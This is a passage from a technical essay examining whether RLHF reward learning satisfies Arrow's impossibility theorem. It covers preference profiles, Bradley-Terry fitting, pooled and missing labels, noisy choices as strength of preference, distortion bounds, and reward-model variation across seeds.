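"Alternative" can therefore mean two things. On the per-prompt reading, the alternatives are the responses to one prompt, and the reward model induces a separate ordering for each prompt. On the global reading, the alternatives are all prompt-response pairs, as Dai and Fleisig chose, and the reward model induces a single ordering.

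On the per-prompt reading, Arrow's theorem applies to each prompt that has at least three responses. If the rule for a prompt has an unrestricted domain and meets the Pareto and independence conditions, someone is a dictator for that prompt, though different prompts can have different dictators. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, explain that separate groups of alternatives can have different dictators when no chain of freely ranked triples connects them. For example, a company that let one doctor settle every ranking of medical answers and one lawyer settle every ranking of legal answers would have a dictator for each prompt but none overall. That may be a sensible arrangement, but it counts as a dictatorship on the per-prompt reading because Arrow's conditions apply to one set of alternatives at a time.

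This reading also assumes that the ordering for a prompt depends only on people's preferences about responses to that prompt. In a real network, labels on responses about contracts can change the scores of responses about recipes, because the same weights process both. One can still define a rule for recipes by holding the labels on other prompts fixed, but each set of contract labels then gives a different rule.

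The global reading demands more of the annotators, because each must have a complete ranking that covers responses to different prompts, such as a clear recipe and a clear contract. Suppose they have such rankings, and consider two profiles with identical preferences between responses to the same prompt. In the first, everyone prefers the clear recipe to the clear contract, and in the second, everyone prefers the contract. If developers collect comparisons only within prompts, they get the same labels from both profiles, so training returns the same ordering. That ordering contradicts a unanimous preference in at least one of the profiles.

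On the global reading, the procedure fails the Pareto condition, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. This is an uninteresting way to avoid a dictator. The condition fails because nobody asked the annotators to compare recipes with contracts, and they may not disagree about them at all. If developers also collected comparisons across prompts, the constants would no longer be free. The global reading would then give a stronger theorem than the per-prompt one, because a rule that met the other conditions would have to make one person the dictator over all prompts.

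The per-prompt reading fits RLHF better. The labels compare responses to the same prompt, and a language model chooses only among answers to the prompt it receives. The ranking across prompts matters only if developers use it, for example by keeping every training example whose reward exceeds one fixed threshold. The labels do not determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards, so they also do not determine which prompts would supply most of the examples kept.

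### Infinitely many texts

The size of the output space does not by itself prevent Arrow's theorem from applying to RLHF, though *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* counts that vast, structured space as a reason to doubt that the theorem settles anything about RLHF. Le Breton and Weymark state the theorem for any set of at least three alternatives, with no upper limit, and adding alternatives only means the proof must cover more pairs.

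Infinity could cause trouble in a different place, because a reward model represents an ordering by numbers, and some orderings of uncountable sets have no numerical representation. The standard example orders points in the plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. Texts don't raise this problem. A text is a finite string over a finite alphabet, so one can list all texts, with shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Call them y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. Given any ordering of them, let

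u(y) = the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every k for which y ranks strictly above yₖ

If y ranks above z, then y ranks above z itself and everything z ranks above, so u(y) is larger than u(z). If y and z tie, they rank above the same texts and get the same number. Every ordering of texts can therefore be represented by scores, so requiring a social ordering to take that form rules out no ordering in principle. A given network may be unable to produce some of these scores, particularly if its internal representation merges different texts.

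In practice, developers also limit the length of a response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model works with) and responses of exactly 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ alternatives, a finite number far above the minimum of three that Arrow's theorem requires.

An infinite set of alternatives weakens one practical argument for orderings, that they let society choose the best alternative. If a reward rises with every word added, the ranking of responses is complete and transitive, but no response is best. Some voting rules also need adjusting, since a Borda total, for example, can be infinite unless the rule weights the wins. These difficulties concern choosing a response or defining a particular rule, and neither is an exception to the theorem.

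### Infinitely many people

Arrow's theorem does require a finite number of individuals, because otherwise the splitting of winning groups in the proof may never end.

Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that infinite societies can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and certain groups of them count as winning. Every group that leaves out only finitely many people wins. For every other division of society into two groups, exactly one side wins. Adding people to a winning group must leave it winning, and the members shared by any two winning groups must also form a winning group. Society ranks y at least as high as z if the people who do so form a winning group.

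The resulting ranking is transitive. If it places y at least as high as z and z at least as high as w, then the people who agree with the first comparison form a winning group, and so do the people who agree with the second. The people in both groups also form a winning group, and they all rank y at least as high as w, so the resulting ranking does too. Nobody is a dictator, because for any one person, all the others form a winning group and prevail when they all disagree with that person. Pareto and independence also hold.

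Under such a rule, either the odd-numbered people always prevail over the even-numbered people, or the reverse. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, analyzed these families of winning groups and argued that something like dictatorship remains. In a society modeled as a continuum, in which no individual has any weight, an arbitrarily small group can dictate. The original proofs also didn't construct a rule that anyone could use. Mihara, in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives a concrete one, but computing its results requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no algorithm can.

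Developers hire finitely many annotators, so this exception doesn't cover actual training runs. Theorists often study an idealized map from population to model, with annotators drawn from a continuous distribution, but the exception doesn't cover the basic Bradley-Terry loss there either. That loss uses only pooled win rates, and no rule that does so can take advantage of the exception. Suppose half of a continuous population prefers y to z and the other half prefers z to y. Under a rule that meets Arrow's conditions, one of the halves is a winning group, so the social ranking reverses if the halves swap preferences. But the win rate is 0.5 both times, so a rule that depends only on win rates would have to give the same ranking.

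### Are preferences over text restricted enough?

The theorem can also fail if some profiles never occur. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black studied in the 1940s. The alternatives lie along a line, and each person has a favorite point and likes the alternatives less and less moving away from it in either direction. If responses differed only in length, for example, each annotator might have an ideal length and like answers less as they got longer or shorter than that.

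When three responses lie on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. This rules out the Condorcet cycle above, in which every alternative is someone's last choice. Black showed that majority voting always gives an ordering when the number of people is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. In that case, it also meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

With an even number of people, social ties may not be transitive. Le Breton and Weymark describe a remedy that adds "phantom voters", whose single-peaked preferences are part of the rule. For n real voters there are n − 1 phantoms, so the total is always odd and unanimous real voters always outvote the phantoms.

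The five annotators from earlier have single-peaked preferences on a line ordered A, B, C, because none of them ranks B last. Annotator 4's new ranking of B, A, C, which changed how the fitted rewards ranked A and B, is also single-peaked on this line. Bradley-Terry fitting therefore violates independence even on a domain where another rule meets every condition, and developers would have to use that other rule to benefit from the restriction on preferences.

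Text also varies in more ways than length. In *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979) considered alternatives that combine amounts of at least three public goods. They showed that Arrow's impossibility still holds under the usual economic assumptions that preferences are continuous and convex and that everyone prefers more of each good.

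Their method applies to domains they called saturating. A pair of alternatives is trivial if somebody could rank it in only one way. A triple is free if everybody could rank it in any of the 13 possible ways. Two pairs are connected if a chain of pairs leads from one to the other and each pair in the chain forms a free triple with the next. A domain is saturating if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and any two of them are connected.

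If everyone has the same range of possible preferences and that range is saturating, Arrow's impossibility follows. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that meets the Pareto and independence conditions has a dictator on each free triple. Neighboring triples in a chain share a pair, and two people can't both dictate on the same pair, so the dictator is the same throughout the chain. On the trivial pairs everyone agrees, so the Pareto condition ensures that society's ranking matches the dictator's there too.

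In Dai and Fleisig's model, an annotator values a text by a weighted sum of its features. If three texts do not lie on one line in feature space, the weights can be chosen to produce any differences in value between them, so all 13 orderings are possible. If annotators may have any weights and no three responses lie on a line, every triple is free, the domain is saturating and the theorem holds. Three responses and two features are enough for this argument. Le Breton and Weymark report the same test for lotteries over prizes, where three lotteries form a free triple if and only if they are not on one line.

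Agreement about what is good helps only a little. Suppose there are two features, such as accuracy and clarity, and everyone wants more of both, but people differ only in how they trade one for the other. A rule can then adopt the preferences of the person with the median trade-off. This rule is not a dictatorship, because that person changes from profile to profile. With three such features and alternatives that can combine them in any amounts, the domain is saturating again, and no rule meets all the conditions.

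Ideal points have the same limitation. If each annotator has an ideal length and an ideal level of formality, and prefers responses closer to that point, the preferences resemble single-peaked ones. However, Le Breton and Weymark report that Arrow's conditions conflict once there are two dimensions, provided the alternatives fill enough of the plane. Texts are separate points and do not fill the plane, so that result applies only by analogy. The argument from weighted features applies to separate points directly.

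Arrow's impossibility can hold even if annotators agree about most text, say because nobody prefers gibberish to a correct answer. In an example from Le Breton and Weymark, everyone ranks the fourth of four alternatives last but may rank the other three in any way. The domain is still saturating, so the impossibility remains. If there are several gibberish texts and people may rank them differently, a rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, for instance by letting one person settle every ranking of good responses and another every ranking of gibberish. But any rule that meets the Pareto and independence conditions still has a dictator over the good responses. Agreement among annotators would prevent this only if it also restricted how they rank the good responses.

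On the per-prompt reading, the answer can vary by prompt. Annotators may all rank the answers to an arithmetic question by correctness, and they may have single-peaked preferences over the length of a summary. When a prompt asks for political or personal advice, nothing seems to stop them from ranking three plausible answers in any order.

### What the scores add to the ranking

Arrow considered Bergson's numbers for social utility unnecessary, but reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. In a common version, the developers look for the policy π, meaning the language model's probability of giving each response, that maximizes

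expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it, and the positive number β sets the price of moving. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) credits this form of the result to Rafailov and colleagues. To see why it is the best policy, write π* for the right-hand side. The developers' objective then equals

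β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

and since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, the maximum is at π = π*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

For two responses to the same prompt, the formula gives

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

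The prompt's constant c(x) cancels, but the difference between the rewards remains. Two reward models can therefore rank every response the same way and still lead to different language models. The table shows a case with β = 1. The first reward model has the scores fitted to the five annotators, and the second has invented scores with the same ordering, B, A, C.

| Response | Reference policy | First model's reward | Resulting policy | Second model's reward | Resulting policy |
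|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 0.31 | 32% | 3.00 | 84% |
| A | 50% | 0 | 58% | 0 | 10% |
| C | 30% | −1.24 | 10% | −0.10 | 6% |

Both reward models rank B first. Yet the language model trained with the first gives A more often than any other response, because B's small lead in reward doesn't make up for A's higher probability under the reference policy. The language model trained with the second gives B 84% of the time. Lowering β has a similar effect to widening the gaps in reward. At β = 0.1, training with the first reward model would make B about nine times as likely as A.

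The trained language model may even be unable to produce the responses at the top of the social ordering. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that this kind of training only reweights responses to which the original model already gives some probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

Some other ways of using a reward model depend only on the ordering. In best-of-n sampling, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares with the method above, the language model generates n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest reward. With n = 2 and the reference policy in the table, the result is B 36% of the time, A 55% and C 9%, whichever of the two reward models is used. *InfAlign* (2024) describes a method that replaces each reward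 with a calibrated one, which reflects where the response ranks among the reference policy's responses. Any strictly increasing transformation of the original rewards leaves the calibrated ones unchanged, so the sizes of the gaps between the original rewards don't matter.

Other transformations can make the prompt's constant matter again. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* recommends applying the function log σ to the reward, so that improving an already good response adds less. Rewards of 1 and 0 then differ by 0.38, but if c(x) adds 3 to both, they differ by only 0.03. Rewards with the same ordering, and even the same original gap, can therefore lead to different policies. To remove the constant, the method first subtracts the reward of a chosen reference response to the same prompt.

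Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores reflects how lopsided the labels are, not how strongly the annotators feel. If all five annotators slightly prefer one response, the fitted gap tends to be larger than if three strongly prefer it and two mildly prefer the other.

A procedure that takes only rankings as input cannot avoid Arrow's theorem by outputting scores. Suppose it turned every profile of rankings into scores, and the orderings those scores induce met all of Arrow's conditions. Keeping only the orderings would then give a social welfare function that the theorem rules out. Maskin's rule of adding up people's grades avoids the theorem because its input contains more than rankings.

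## Do the collected comparisons make up a preference profile?

Arrow's function takes one complete ordering of the alternatives from every individual. A preference dataset contains only choices between responses, spread over thousands of prompts, with different people choosing for different prompts.

### What developers collect

OpenAI's dataset for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is one of the best-known. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 33,000 prompts for the reward model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time.

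Such second opinions are rare in training data. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), each comparison usually has at most one annotator, because a second would roughly double the cost.

A full profile would need far more labels. If all 40 contractors judged every pair among nine responses, one prompt would need 1,440 labels instead of 36. Contractors with consistent preferences could skip some pairs, but ranking nine responses can still take each of them at least 19 comparisons. There are 362,880 possible rankings without ties, and in the worst case each answer rules out no more than half of those remaining. Even then, the profile would cover only the nine responses that the language model happened to generate.

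*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that comes somewhat closer to a profile. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and the paper describes it as the first dataset with this kind of overlap. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The developers also deliberately varied the responses to each prompt, because ordinary samples from a language model are so alike that choices among them reveal little about how people's preferences differ.

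But these annotators each choose one favorite. Picking the best of four responses settles only three of the six pairwise comparisons, so ten such choices show what each person puts first but not anyone's complete ranking.

Agreement rates don't reveal the contractors' individual preferences either. If the contractors split in the same proportion on every pair, 73% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. They would agree equally often if they all had the same preferences and each mislabeled 16% of pairs by accident, but then there would be no conflict of preferences to resolve.

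The data therefore differ from full information about people's preferences in three ways. Most pairs have no label from most people. The standard loss pools the labels and ignores who gave them. And a label records which response someone preferred, but not by how much. Arrow's profiles also leave out strength of preference, so the third difference is not a defect by his standard.

### Pooled labels

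Suppose developers could collect unlimited labels on every pair from either of these two populations:

| Population | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| One | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Two | B, A, C | C, A, B |

In both populations, half of the people prefer A to B, half prefer B to C, and half prefer A to C. The pooled win rates are all 50%, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C equal scores both times. More labels would not help tell the two populations apart, and neither would another loss function that used only the pooled win rates.

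The populations still differ. Everyone in population one ranks B in the middle, and everyone in population two ranks A in the middle. A voting rule that picks the option the fewest people rank last would choose B in population one and A in population two. No procedure that uses only pooled labels can implement that rule.

It might seem to follow that reward learning cannot be a social welfare function, because it cannot recover the profile. But Arrow's definition requires only that each profile lead to one social ordering. Different profiles may lead to the same ordering, and under a rule that returns A, B, C whatever people want, they all do. If W stands for the step from a profile to its win rates, and g for the step from win rates to an ordering, then

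f(profile) = g(W(profile))

is a function from profiles to orderings, even though W discards information. The Borda count has this structure as well. It uses only pairwise totals, ties all three responses in both populations, and is a standard example of a social welfare function. Social choice theorists call rules of this kind C2 rules, and most of the alignment methods that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* surveys have the same restriction.

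Pooling limits which rules developers can use. It excludes dictatorship, for example, at least when two or more annotators label the same pairs. If two of them swap rankings, the pooled labels and the result stay the same, so neither can be the one who always prevails.

Developers could recover some of the lost information by recording who gave each label. Suppose each person in the two populations compares A with B and also B with C. In population one, the people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. In population two, the people who prefer A to B prefer C to B. The paired answers distinguish the two populations even though their win rates are identical. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports more generally that, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of voter types, whereas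 one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly divided. The basic Bradley-Terry loss does not use annotators' identities even when the dataset records them.

### Missing pairs

One way to handle missing pairs is to treat each annotator's labels as a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Some versions of Arrow's theorem apply to partial orderings.

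In *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues let both individuals and society leave alternatives incomparable. Arrow's conditions are compatible if society may do so. The Pareto rule, for example, ranks two alternatives when everyone ranks them the same way and leaves them incomparable otherwise. It respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator. Of the five annotators from earlier, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so the rule would put B above C and leave A unranked against both.

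A reward model cannot follow the Pareto rule, because any two scores are comparable. Pini and colleagues prove an impossibility that covers this case. Their theorem applies when there are at least two individuals and three alternatives, and individuals may submit any partial ordering. In the social ordering, either all the top alternatives or all the bottom alternatives must be tied with each other. Any rule that then meets the Pareto and independence conditions has a "weak dictator". Whenever this person strictly prefers one alternative to another, society either agrees or leaves the two incomparable. A reward model's ordering is complete, so it has no incomparable alternatives, and this person gets their way on every pair they strictly rank. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) gives a slightly stronger version, in which the impossibility holds even when individuals' orderings are restricted in the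 same way as the social ordering.

Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, study rules that take partial orderings and return a complete ranking, the combination most like reward learning. They find that even a dictatorship can violate independence. Suppose the dictator ranks A over C and has no opinion about B, so the rule must place B itself, and it returns A, B, C. The dictator then switches to C over A, while everyone else's rankings stay the same. Nobody has changed their view of A against B or of B against C, so independence requires A to stay above B and B above C. By transitivity, A stays above C, which contradicts the dictator's new ranking. Puppe and Tasnádi show that a contradiction arises wherever the rule puts B.

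Puppe and Tasnádi conclude that no rule can meet the Pareto condition, independence and a condition they call information monotonicity if individuals may rank anything from a single pair to all the alternatives. Information monotonicity requires that if society already ranks A above B, and someone who had no opinion on the pair comes to prefer A, society must not reverse its ranking. Without this requirement, they can construct a rule for two voters that meets the other two conditions and has no dictator, but under that rule an alternative can fall in the social ranking because a voter adds it to the top of their list.

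These theorems don't transfer directly to preference datasets, for two reasons.

Developers decide which pairs each annotator sees. Suppose there are three annotators and three responses, and each annotator labels a different pair. Only eight sets of strict labels are possible. No pair has a label from everyone, so Arrow's Pareto condition, read literally, never applies. A rule that always returns the ranking A, B, C then meets the Pareto condition and independence, and it has no dictator, since any annotator can give a label that contradicts the ranking. Arrow's impossibility does not arise here because the conditions are so weak that even a rule that ignores all the labels can meet them.

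The other difficulty is that a Bradley-Terry fit depends on the labels themselves, which can differ even when the partial orderings are the same. Suppose annotator 1 prefers A to B and B to C, and annotator 2 prefers C to A. These three labels form a cycle, so the best fit is a three-way tie. If annotator 1 also compares A with C and prefers A, the best fit puts A about 0.42 above B and B about 0.42 above C. Neither annotator's ordering has changed, because annotator 1's preference for A over C already followed from the other two. To count as a function of partial orderings, the procedure would have to fill in every comparison that follows by transitivity before fitting, or fix in advance which pairs each annotator labels.

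### One annotator for each pair

Xiao and colleagues define a profile much more broadly than Arrow does. Each individual's entry is a set of pairwise choices that may be incomplete or even cyclic. They then assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, though different pairs may have different annotators.

Under this assumption, they prove that Bradley-Terry fitting has two properties it otherwise lacks:

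- Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every other response by majority comes first.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority results form a ranking, the fit returns that ranking.

With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda total is the number of other responses it beats. Among m responses, one that beats all the others has a total of m − 1, and each of the others has at most m − 2 because it has lost at least once. If the labels form a ranking, the totals run from m − 1 down to 0 in the same order. The fitted rewards put the responses in the same order as their Borda totals, so they reproduce the ranking.

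Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. The difficulty is that the "majority" on each pair is one person. The five annotators show what can go wrong, since A beats each of the other responses among them by three votes to two. Suppose the developers give each pair to one of the five, chosen at random and separately for each pair. The label on B and C always favors B, because all five agree on that pair, and the other two labels can come out in four ways:

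| Label on A and B | Label on A and C | Chance | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 36% | A, B, C |
| B | A | 24% | B, A, C |
| B | C | 16% | B, C, A |
| A | C | 24% | Three-way tie |

A, the majority's favorite, is the sole winner in 36% of cases, and B in 40%. The fit is always faithful to its three labels, as the theorem implies, but that gives little assurance that it reflects the five people's preferences. Xiao and colleagues say the consistency is "largely incidental" and results from developers' limited budgets.

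They also show that, under the same assumption, the fit violates a Pareto condition stronger than Arrow's. Their condition requires the fit to rank A above B whenever every label on that pair favors A. When each pair has only one label, the fit must therefore agree with every label, which is impossible if the labels form a cycle. Arrow's condition concerns what every individual prefers, and he assumes that no individual's preferences are cyclic, so the example doesn't show that reward learning violates Arrow's Pareto condition.

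For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair, then fitting the rewards to the winners. This ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, a voting method called the Copeland rule. The five annotators' labels would give the order A, B, C, whereas ordinary fitting gives B, A, C. Given complete rankings, this procedure meets the Pareto condition and both majority conditions, but it needs many more annotators per prompt than developers usually hire.

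The assumption that pairs are labeled separately may not hold for InstructGPT's contractors. Xiao and colleagues argue that nothing seems to require a labeler to give a strict ranking, but the passage they quote from Ouyang and colleagues refers to responses "to rank". If one contractor ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels on that prompt form a complete ordering with no cycles, and the profile contains only one individual. A reward model that was free to score those responses would reproduce the contractor's ranking, whatever it was, so on the per-prompt reading the contractor is a dictator in a society of one. Different people's preferences could be combined only across prompts, through the network's shared weights.

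### Whether noisy labels carry more than ranks

The labels have so far seemed to contain less information than a profile, but they may also contain something a profile leaves out, which is how strongly people prefer one option to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who slightly prefers A to B will choose B more often than someone who greatly prefers A. If this noise in people's choices reveals how strongly they feel, reward learning might escape Arrow's theorem in the same way that adding up grades does.

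Amartya Sen had examined the general question in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He replaced each person's ordering with a utility function, so that a rule takes in numbers for each person and alternative and gives out a social ordering. He also considered what follows if nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. In that case the zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, so the social ordering must stay the same when

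uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ, with bᵢ > 0

for any aᵢ and bᵢ, chosen separately for each person. The differences within one person's scale still mean something. It makes sense to say that a person's preference for A over B is twice as strong as their preference for B over C.

Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility still holds when a rule takes utility functions as input. With at least three alternatives, any such rule has a dictator if it accepts all utility functions, respects unanimity and satisfies independence, which means that the social ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.

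The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. Suppose someone's utilities for x and y are 10 and 0 in one profile and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. Multiplying the first pair by 0.01 and adding 0.5 gives the second. A similar rescaling works for any two pairs of numbers in the same order, and if the person is indifferent in both profiles, adding a constant is enough. The rescaling also changes this person's utilities for other alternatives, but independence makes those irrelevant to x and y. The rule must therefore rank x against y the same way in both profiles whenever each person does, whatever the size of the gaps. Since only people's orderings affect how the rule ranks any pair, Arrow's theorem applies.

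To see what noisy labels add, suppose annotator i chooses y over z with probability

σ(βᵢ[uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z)])

where βᵢ is larger for people who choose more consistently. If the annotator could make the same choice many times, afresh each time, the developers could estimate this probability and take its log odds, which equal

βᵢ[uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z)]

If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the log odds of those choices are about 1 and 2. On that scale, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, which a ranking cannot show.

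But the labels reveal only the product of βᵢ and the utility difference. They measure each person's preferences in units of that person's own noise. Take two annotators who disagree about A and B:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A, 88% of the time | B, 73% of the time | |
| Log odds in favor of A | 2 | −1 | |
| Utility gap if β is 1 for both | 2 | −1 | 1, so A is better |
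| Utility gap if β is 4 for annotator 1 and 0.5 for annotator 2 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5, so B is better |

Both assumptions about β predict the same labels, so the labels cannot show whether Annotator 1 cares more about the choice or is just a more careful reader. To say that A has the higher total utility, the developers must assume something about how the two people's noise compares, and assuming a common β amounts to an interpersonal comparison of utility.

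Under that assumption, a rule can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by adding up all the annotators' log odds for each pair and ranking y above z if the total is positive. The total equals the difference between y's and z's sums of βᵢuᵢ, so the result is always an ordering. The rule respects unanimity and has no dictator, and its ranking of y and z depends only on how people choose between those two. This is possible because the rule uses more than rankings and treats one person's unit of noise as equal to another's. It also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. An annotator who always made the same choice between y and z would have infinite log odds and would outweigh any number of annotators whose choices sometimes varied.

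Ordinary reward learning pools the comparisons, which averages the annotators' probabilities instead of adding their log odds. Suppose one annotator chooses A over B 99.3% of the time, and two others each choose B over A 82% of the time. Their log odds in favor of A are 5, −1.5 and −1.5, which add up to 2, so the summing rule ranks A first. But A's pooled win rate is only 45%, so a Bradley-Terry fit to this pair ranks B first. With a single label from each person, developers could not calculate the individual log odds anyway.

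Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can lose. They give each user their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for everyone, and judge a method by the average utility of the responses it selects. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Many repeated choices from a single user would make a distortion of 1 possible, because they reveal that user's utilities up to an added constant, but one choice from each of many users would not.

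The proof uses a population that gives a 50% win rate on every pair, like the two populations above, but with strengths of preference. In a version with β = 5, about 20% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 80% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. The large group's mild preference exactly balances the small group's strong one, so A wins half of its comparisons with each of the other responses. Those responses also split evenly among themselves. A's average utility is about 0.20 and every other response's is about 0.08, but the pooled labels don't distinguish A from the rest.

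When each user gives one label and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound for the Borda count equal to the square of this number. Their version of RLHF follows the Borda count when nothing keeps the language model close to its reference policy.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
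|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as β rises and people choose more consistently. This makes sense if noise carries information about how strongly they prefer a response, rather than just adding error. When people choose without any noise, a label shows only which response they prefer, and the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

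These results assume the interpersonal comparison that Sen's theorem shows to be necessary. A common β and a common range from 0 to 1 put everyone's utilities on the same scale, and "average utility" has no clear meaning without them. Gölz and colleagues therefore bound how well pooled labels serve a goal that Arrow thought had no empirical basis.

One could try to justify the comparison by asking people. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed using "extended preferences", which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue in *Aggregating extended preferences* that this approach faces a problem related to Arrow's theorem, because someone still has to combine different people's extended preferences. They recommend combining them with rules that violate independence.

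Developers could also record how long annotators take to decide, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* mentions as a possible sign of how strongly they feel. These times still wouldn't put different annotators' preferences on a common scale, since some people read faster than others.

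## Do the same preferences always produce the same reward model?

A function returns one output for each input, so a social welfare function must give the same social ordering whenever people have the same preferences. In reward learning, other things affect the result at two stages:

labels = L(preferences, sampling plan)

reward model = T(labels, base model, settings, seed)

The sampling plan determines which annotators judge which responses. The base model is the language model that developers turn into a reward model. The settings include the learning rate, when training stops, and any regularization, which penalizes large scores or large changes to the network. The seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator, which determines, for example, the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the training examples.

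None of these is anyone's preference about responses, and developers don't have a standard choice for every one. Lambert writes that best practices for training reward models are not strongly established and depend on the application.

The sampling plan alone can change the ranking, as it did in the earlier example where one randomly chosen annotator judged each pair.

### How the order of the labels can matter

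Suppose the dataset has one label for each pair, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. As with the earlier cycle, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. But training moves toward that minimum in small steps, usually in a single pass through the data.

Let all the scores start at zero. Each label then raises the chosen response's score, and lowers the rejected one's, by

1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

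which is gradient descent with a step size of one. If the label on A and B comes first, A rises to 0.5 and B falls to −0.5. The label on B and C then moves each of those scores by 0.62, which leaves B at 0.12 and C at −0.62. The label on C and A moves those two by 0.75, so C ends at 0.13 and A at −0.25.

| Order of the labels | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | −0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | C, B, A |
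| B over C, C over A, A over B | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0.12 | A, C, B |
| C over A, A over B, B over C | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.25 | B, A, C |

Training on the same three labels in three different orders ranks a different response first each time. Further passes with smaller and smaller steps would bring the scores together, but even the smallest gap between scores affects the ranking. A cycle is an extreme case. If the labels clearly favored one response, their order would matter much less.

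### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

The most informative experiment on seeds is from 2023. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained T5, a language model from Google, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in a seed that set their initial weights and the sample of pretraining text they saw. The researchers then turned each version into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. They used two sets of human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and one of a digital assistant's replies. (A third task, on factual accuracy, did not use preference labels.)

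On comparisons held out from the same datasets, the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the average was 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on the assistant's replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write several responses to each prompt, and checked how often two reward models picked the same one as best. These are the results for the largest reward models:

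| Responses per prompt | Agreement by chance | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 4 | 25% | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| 16 | 6% | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

The row for two responses is the most relevant to orderings, because picking the better of two responses is the same as ranking them. Two reward models with the same pretraining ranked about 14% of pairs of summaries in opposite ways, and two with different pretraining did so for about 22%. These figures correspond to Kendall's τ values of about 0.72 and 0.56, where −1 means opposite rankings and 1 means identical ones. Agreement on the best response falls as the number of responses grows, as expected when more of them are close competitors.

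The largest reward models agreed with each other less often than the smallest ones did. When they chose from 64 summaries, models with the same pretraining agreed 59% of the time at the smallest size and 43% at the largest. Models with different pretraining agreed 30% of the time at the smallest size and 26% at the largest.

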